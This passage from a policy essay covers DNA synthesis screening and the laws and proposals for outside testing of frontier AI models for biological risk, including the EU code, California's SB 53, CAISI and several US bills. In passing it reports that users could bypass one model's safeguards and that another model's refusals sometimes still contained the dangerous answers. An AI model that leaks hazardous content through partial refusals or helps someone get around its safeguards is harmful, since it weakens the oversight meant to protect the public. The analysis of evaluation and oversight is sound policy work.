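*P* = (1 − *s*) ÷ (1 − *s*(1 − *r*))

With 80% coverage and 90% recognition, the chance that an order is refused (*s*) is 0.72. If half of all refusals end the attempt, the attacker's chance of eventually succeeding (*P*) is about 44%. With only 25% coverage, it is about 87%. If refusals never end an attempt, *P* is 100% at either level of coverage, because a persistent attacker eventually succeeds. Reports and records therefore matter as much as the software in this calculation. The numbers are illustrative, and they probably understate the benefit of screening because they leave out people deterred by the fear of being caught.

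The calculation also assumes that the attacker cannot tell which companies screen, so the essay warns against publishing lists of them. Under the American policy, researchers have to know which certified suppliers they may buy from, so the policy gives up some of the attacker's uncertainty in return for better enforcement.

The United States has about 25% of the world's roughly 200 makers of gene-length DNA, China 33% and the European Union 11%. Even if every company in all three screened its orders, coverage would be about 69%, still short of the target. But these are shares of companies, and a few large ones may fill most of the orders. National rules can also affect companies abroad. At least one German company adopted better screening software because its customers wanted to remain eligible for American grants. Hopkins (2026) suggests in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection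 point* that access to the American market could spread screening more effectively than diplomacy.

Little public evidence shows how well companies screen orders today. A 2025 study suggested that many companies had shipped potentially dangerous sequences without adequate checks, but other specialists disputed its methods. The Sentinel Bio staff write that several unpublished studies, including one they helped with, support the general finding. Outsiders cannot examine any of these studies.

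### One layer of nine

Screening is one of nine layers in the defence strategy that RAND published in August 2026. Three others restrict access to dangerous information and AI tools, for example through safeguards for open models and vetted access to sensitive systems. Another three are meant to deter attacks through early warning, tracing an attack to its source, and rapid response. The last two are monitoring how people use AI models and sharing warning signs among companies, agencies and governments.

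Guerra said in her interview with RAND (2026) that no single layer is "bulletproof". If three layers fail independently and an attacker has a 50% chance of getting past each, the chance of getting past all three is 12.5%. But a single AI system could weaken several layers at once, by supplying missing knowledge and by helping someone obtain controlled materials. Guerra lists the second as a separate category of AI risk. This makes the synthesis screening tasks in Anthropic's and SecureBio's evaluations useful, since they test whether a model could undermine a defence outside the AI industry.

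Sentinel Bio, which funds much of the work on screening, writes in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) that checking gene-length orders is no longer enough by itself and that AI agents may make many current screening procedures inadequate unless they are updated. It remains optimistic about better software, but says it would give screening a lower priority if it became less robust than hoped. Sentinel has also started a programme on other controls, covering contract laboratories and live pathogens.

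Alexanian, the third of these authors, built IBBIS's tool and joined Sentinel in November to run its DNA programme. Sentinel's staff estimate that fewer than 50 people in the world work full-time on DNA synthesis security. In a field this small, the same people often write the software, test it and decide which projects get funding, so independent criticism is harder to find.

### Rules for someone else's industry

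AI companies have an obvious reason to favour screening, since DNA makers have to do it. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* counts this as an advantage, because governments can more easily agree on a measure that places little burden on AI developers. A sceptic could point out that the chief executives who signed the June letter asked Congress to regulate another industry against a danger that their own products may be increasing, and that the letter commits their companies to nothing. The campaign also has links to the companies. According to the Institute for Progress' *Joshua Monrad*, the Sentinel Bio co-founder, who signed the letter, also advises the OpenAI Foundation on biosecurity.

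The DNA makers' support partly answers this objection. In The Scientist's *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, the head of one such company asks for a single federal standard with audits and penalties. Large DNA makers also stand to gain, since many already pay for screening and a law would impose the same cost on cheaper competitors. Hopkins lists regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes rules to suit itself, among the policy's risks. But the law would work by making those competitors pay for screening, so the companies' self-interest is a weak argument against it.

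The better argument for screening is that a DNA maker can check orders whether the customer used a closed or an open-weight AI model, while safeguards on a closed model do not prevent misuse of an open-weight one. ChinaTalk notes that screening would be especially useful in China, where open models are more common and safeguards on models are harder to enforce.

This is a good reason to add screening but not to relax the safeguards on AI models, because screening does not protect against chemical weapons or against an attacker who already has a live pathogen and wants advice on using it. The motives of the people who signed the letter do not affect whether screening works. They matter more if a company cites its support for screening as a reason to avoid controls on itself.

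AI companies could pay for more of the screening. Sentinel is supporting work on a shared credential that would let researchers prove their legitimacy once, for both DNA makers and AI platforms. If Anthropic and OpenAI, which already run their own vetting, helped fund a common system, small DNA makers could pay less to verify customers, the most expensive part of screening.

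## Proposals and laws that would require outside testing

No federal law lets the government test AI models the way it will soon test DNA suppliers' screening. In the United States, a developer decides who tests a model, what they may examine and whether to act on the results. OpenAI, for instance, gave SecureBio eight days with GPT-5.5, and neither organisation reported any change to the model as a result.

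*Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, SecureBio's essay for policymakers, says that outside evaluators' access varies by developer, that companies often define the scope of the testing themselves, and that nothing ensures companies act on the findings. Lawmakers can address each of these problems separately. Some existing laws only require a company to disclose whether it used outside evaluators, while some bills in Congress would let the government block a model that fails testing.

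### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks, but it does not require outside evaluation. A code of practice published in July 2025 calls for outside evaluation, and developers can sign it to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Meta refused, so it must show compliance another way.

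Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their models for each major risk, including help with biological weapons, in addition to their own tests. A developer can skip the outside test if the new model is about as safe as, or safer than, a reference model whose risks are already well understood. It can also skip the test if it searched early for a qualified evaluator, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found none. In that case, it must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the model's risks are acceptable.

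The first exception depends on the developer's own comparison, and SecureBio's two different scores for GPT-5.5 show how much such comparisons can shift with the version and settings. The second could matter a great deal in biology, where qualified evaluators are scarce. Still, the code reverses the usual position by requiring a company to have a reason for going without an outside test.

The code also applies after a model's release. Signatories agree to give independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable versions and to those with the fewest safeguards, unless the first exception applies. They also agree not to retaliate against good-faith testing. Such access would have solved SecureBio's main difficulty with GPT-5.5, whose refusals hid much of what it could do.

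The European Commission can also test models without relying on the evaluators that companies choose. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand access to a model, appoint independent experts to evaluate it, and require the developer to restrict or withdraw it. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

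The Commission needs its own tests to use these powers, and it has hired nonprofits to supply them. SecureBio (2026) announced in February that a consortium it belongs to had won the part of a Commission tender covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit, leads the consortium, whose other members are SaferAI, GovAI, Nemesys Insights and Equistamp. Over three years, SecureBio will adapt existing tests such as the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), write new ones where coverage is poor, measure how human experts perform, and build the software to run the tests consistently.

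The new tests and the human comparisons are probably the most valuable part of this work, since VCT can no longer rule out risk. The contract also gives SecureBio a client with legal power over the companies whose models it tests, which no grant or licence can do. But SecureBio works for some of those companies too, so the Commission will need to know which developers have already seen which test questions.

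### California and New York

The American states that have regulated frontier AI rely mainly on disclosure. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the laws in California, New York and Illinois as concerned with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework explaining, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the safeguards against them. When they release a new frontier model, they must also summarise how far outside evaluators were involved. New York's RAISE Act, which was amended to closely resemble SB 53, takes effect in January 2027 and includes similar duties. Neither state requires a company to hire an evaluator. In 2024, California's legislature passed a bill that would have required annual audits, but the governor vetoed it.

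A company can therefore comply with SB 53 by reporting truthfully that no outsider tested its model for biological risk. This requirement is weak, but it has some use because it makes gaps in testing easier to find at every large developer, including those that would not disclose them voluntarily. The reviewers of Mythos 5.1, for example, could criticise the lack of outside biological testing because the system card described outside tests for other risks but none for this one.

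According to SecureBio, a 2026 Virginia law directs a state commission to study a voluntary scheme in which developers would submit their systems to expert bodies and earn a seal of approval if the systems passed.

### Federal testing without a federal duty

The US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the Commerce Department. It began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in 2025. FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* notes that Congress has never formally authorised it. A House draft from June 2026 would have authorised it, with $100 million a year for three years.

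CAISI works through voluntary agreements with developers. Jassi Pannu of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security told a House subcommittee in December 2025 that companies could report their safety tests to CAISI but were not federally required to (Pannu 2025, in *Examining Biosecurity at the Intersection of AI and Biology*). She welcomed CAISI's tests of whether language models could contribute to biological threats, but pointed out that biological AI tools and automated laboratories had received less attention. She asked Congress to give CAISI the authority to define which few biological models deserve scrutiny and the resources to develop tests for them.

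Nonprofits already do part of CAISI's work. SecureBio had a contract with CAISI for biological evaluations before it won its European contract. This arrangement gives a government team access to virologists it might struggle to recruit, and lets the team use SecureBio's methods on models that a company would not show to a nonprofit.

An executive order of 2 June 2026 kept the system voluntary. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the order told agencies to develop a framework that would let developers give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The order explicitly does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval.

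Within weeks the government intervened anyway. When Anthropic released Fable, officials worried that users could bypass its safeguards and use its hacking abilities. By SecureBio's account, they raised these concerns informally, and the Commerce Department reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to bar foreign nationals from the model. Anthropic withdrew the model worldwide, and the department later lifted the restrictions. SecureBio argues that a similarly rushed response over biology would be more dangerous, because biological abilities are harder to measure and experts have not agreed on what should count as dangerous.

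The newest federal measure is also voluntary. On 3 December, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed with the White House to hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety" by the end of the month, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Board committees are to review the companies' compliance by the end of January. President Trump has called the underlying accord "morally binding". The companies will still choose who tests their models, because they hire the auditors themselves. An auditor of general safety controls may also have no biologists on its staff.

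### What SecureBio and Anthropic propose

SecureBio wants the federal government to require independent biological tests of any model it buys or uses. Developers that submit their models for testing and fix the risks testers find would receive some protection from lawsuits. SecureBio also calls for standard tests, run with the same settings on every model, and for a national system that keeps advanced biological capabilities from unverified users by default.

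Using the government's purchasing power is practical because agencies can set terms for what they buy. But a developer that does not sell to the government, such as a foreign company that releases open-weight models, could ignore the requirement unless an agency wanted to use its model. The DNA policy uses federal research money in much the same way and has a similar gap. SecureBio sells the kind of test the rule would require, so it would benefit commercially.

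The liability protection is more contentious. Testing for danger creates a record that someone could later use against the developer in court, so SecureBio reasons that protection would encourage companies to test early. Anthropic opposes the general idea, though it would stand to gain from such protection. It proposes that compliance with federal rules should not give a company immunity or a safe harbour under state law. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of another policy blueprint, likewise favours liability without a blanket safe harbour, on the grounds that this would attach consequences to a developer's other duties.

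SecureBio's version is narrower than a blanket exemption, since a company would have to act on what the testers found. But somebody would have to decide whether the company had done enough, and it isn't obvious how to fix a model that gets a high benchmark score. Liability is also a weak deterrent for the worst cases, because a pandemic on the scale of COVID-19 would cost far more than any AI company could pay. The threat of a lawsuit, and protection from one, may therefore influence developers less than either side assumes.

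Anthropic (2026) published its Advanced AI Framework in June. The framework would apply to companies that train very large models and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. Within six months of a law's passage, each company would have to engage at least one qualified evaluator regularly. The evaluator would see the company's most capable models and unredacted risk reports, question its staff, and publish a review saying whether it disagreed with the company's conclusions. The evaluator would have to protect confidential information but could otherwise generally publish what it chose.

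This would require every large developer to have regular outside reviews like SecureBio's review of Anthropic's February report. It would not necessarily have exposed the missing classifiers on contractors' traffic, which Anthropic's own staff had overlooked. Dario Amodei's later proposal comes closer to doing so. On 30 November, he called for evaluators with "employee-like access" inside companies and for government authority to block unsafe models, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*.

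The June framework leaves enforcement open and lists options. Under one, an agency could seek fines or limits on deployment if a company skipped the evaluation, hired an evaluator who was unqualified or had a conflict of interest, or gave the evaluator too little time or access. The agency could also act if either the company's own assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophe. To limit political abuse, the law could bar the agency from acting on its own view of the risk. The evaluator's judgement would then have legal consequences, which would give companies much more reason to want a lenient evaluator.

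In October, Anthropic's representatives circulated a draft bill in Congress. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, citing Politico, reports that evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report any "imminent" risk within 72 hours of finishing an assessment. Only a federal judge could then suspend a model. The risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent, and involve either more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people.

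Anthropic said the bill reflected its framework, but the reported test is narrower than the "significant risk" standard in the June document. A test of imminence suits cyberattacks better than biological weapons. Anthropic thinks a novice would need help over weeks or months, so a model could substantially increase the danger without any attack being imminent. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival House bill.

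### The bills in Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three broad proposals on frontier AI, none of which had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, but they differ on who would test the models.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a licensing system requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent verification organisations, private bodies that check developers against set standards, would carry out the evaluations. The revised FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, also relies on such organisations but sets no binding federal safety standards.

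The SAFE AI Act would instead place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before internal use and before public release. Its sponsors, two Democrats and a Republican, published an outline on 19 November. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes the act as a minimum that states could exceed. Testing before internal use would cover models that a company never releases, such as the one Anthropic is keeping to itself. Most provisions would take effect after 18 months, but the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately.

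| Rule or proposal | Who tests | Access | What can follow a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code and AI Act | Evaluators the developer appoints, or experts the Commission appoints | Includes versions with the fewest safeguards | The Commission can restrict or withdraw the model |
| California and New York | Whoever the developer chooses, or nobody | The developer decides | The developer must follow its own published framework |
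| SecureBio's proposal | Independent evaluators, for models the government buys or uses | "Meaningful" access to the model | Developers that fix the problem gain legal protection |
| Anthropic's June framework | At least one qualified evaluator | Top models, unredacted reports and answers from staff | An agency could seek fines or limits on deployment |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Before release | The government can refuse approval |
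| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government staff inside the company | Before internal or public use | The Commerce Secretary can block release |

Payment arrangements are less developed. The European Commission pays for the tests it commissions, and the government would presumably pay its own evaluators under the SAFE AI Act. Anthropic's June framework favours government money or a common industry fund, so that no evaluator depends on the company it examines. Its October draft would reportedly let a company pay its evaluator directly as long as the fee did not depend on the outcome, a rule SecureBio already follows. SecureBio's essay calls for the government to require tests but does not say who should pay for them.

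A fourth bill, the American AI Security Act from Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, addresses biological weapons directly. It would give the National Security Agency (NSA) 30 days, or 60 with an extension, to review whether a model could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Developers would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before deploying the model, but they could go ahead if the government missed the deadline. The NSA specialises in codes and electronic intelligence, so it would need biologists from elsewhere. Sixty days would be enough for benchmarks and red-teaming but not for a laboratory trial like Active Site's.

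The prospects of all these bills are uncertain. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January must start again. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats will then control both chambers and seem eager to act on AI, but the president has repeatedly rejected new regulation. Schiff argues that a law is needed because competition makes voluntary restraint hard to sustain. In MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*, he cites "too much profit motive" and a collective action problem, in which a company that takes more care than its rivals risks falling behind.

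### Whether there are enough evaluators

Mandatory testing would need more qualified testers than exist today. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) reports that most of the people able to evaluate frontier systems work for the companies that build them, and that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector. Even fewer people are qualified to test for biological risks, because that also requires expertise in biology.

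The work may be manageable if the law covers only the largest developers. The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five frontier companies. If each released four models a year that needed a biological assessment, and each assessment took one team four weeks, the work would total 80 team-weeks a year. Two teams could complete that with some time to spare. Faster releases or tests of internal models would add work, but the testing profession would still be small compared with financial auditing.

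However, two teams would not be enough to make the system independent. Anthropic suggests in its framework that agencies rate evaluators and randomly assign the best ones to companies, so that developers cannot choose a lenient reviewer. Random assignment achieves little if only one or two groups are qualified and they have already worked for the company in question. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification, argues for "a competitive market of independent verifiers" in a statement carried by Capitol Releases. A legal duty would attract new evaluators by creating steady demand, but the market could also reward leniency if companies choose their own verifier. It seems better to pay for new evaluators before the duty begins, as Anthropic suggests.

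### Secrets and small developers

Outside testers need sensitive material, including models without safeguards and details of how those safeguards work. Each organisation with access is another possible source of leaks. Anthropic would therefore require evaluators to maintain security in proportion to what they can see, which could be expensive for a nonprofit. Gottheimer argues that outside groups lack the security clearances and capacity to replace government reviews.

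His point is strongest for tests that depend on intelligence about real weapons programmes, but much of the useful evidence does not require such intelligence. SecureBio found without classified information that GPT-5.5's refusals sometimes contained answers, and it published the finding, which a government reviewer might have kept secret.

Cost is a more serious objection for small developers than for large ones. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, about 0.2% of the $1 billion in annual research spending at which Anthropic's proposed duties could begin. A university group could not afford such a trial. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors answered this concern by tying its duties to large research budgets. One supporter quoted in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, says this lets smaller innovators avoid "unnecessary federal red tape".

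Size thresholds solve the cost problem but exempt some developers whose models may be dangerous. A $500 million revenue threshold would exempt most of the biological AI tools in RAND Europe's index, however capable, because few of their makers earn close to that much. Anthropic accepts that a threshold based on capability may become necessary as dangerous models get cheaper to train. Pannu's proposal suits biological tools better because CAISI would define the few capabilities that matter and leave alone developers whose models lack them. The government could also pay for the tests, to spare small laboratories the cost without exempting their riskiest models.

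### Government testers and nonprofits

If governments can test models themselves, they may not need nonprofits to do it. Anthropic says in its framework that government evaluation could eventually supplement or even replace independent evaluators. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that, because there are so few frontier companies, a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a private system built from scratch. A government can also compel access, pay its own staff and draw on classified intelligence.

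But a government tester depends on budgets and political priorities. The institute warns that requiring testing before release is effective only if CAISI has enough staff and tools to keep up with every release. CAISI has already changed its name and purpose after a change of president. The government also has disputes with developers. CNA notes that the administration banned Anthropic from the Pentagon four months before it forced the company to suspend its most advanced models. The June order may have been justified, but published evidence from an outside evaluator would have made that easier to judge.

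Nonprofits would probably keep a role in testing under any of these systems, because both CAISI and the European Commission already buy biological tests from them. Their freedom to publish is less certain. A nonprofit that tests a model for a government may have to leave publication to the government, and one that works inside a company may need the company's approval. Anthropic's framework would protect an evaluator's right to publish criticism. A law that relies on government testers could give their contractors the same protection, with exceptions for infohazards and classified material.

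SecureBio concedes that policymakers still have to decide who can declare that a model has crossed a dangerous line, and what should happen next. The companies' own thresholds have had the same problem, and even a well-staffed tester with full access would face it. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 66% of BioTIER's high-risk prompts, but no existing law or agreed standard sets a minimum refusal rate for release. Under a licensing system like MONITOR's, an official would have to decide whether each model's rate was acceptable, using evidence that specialists still interpret differently.
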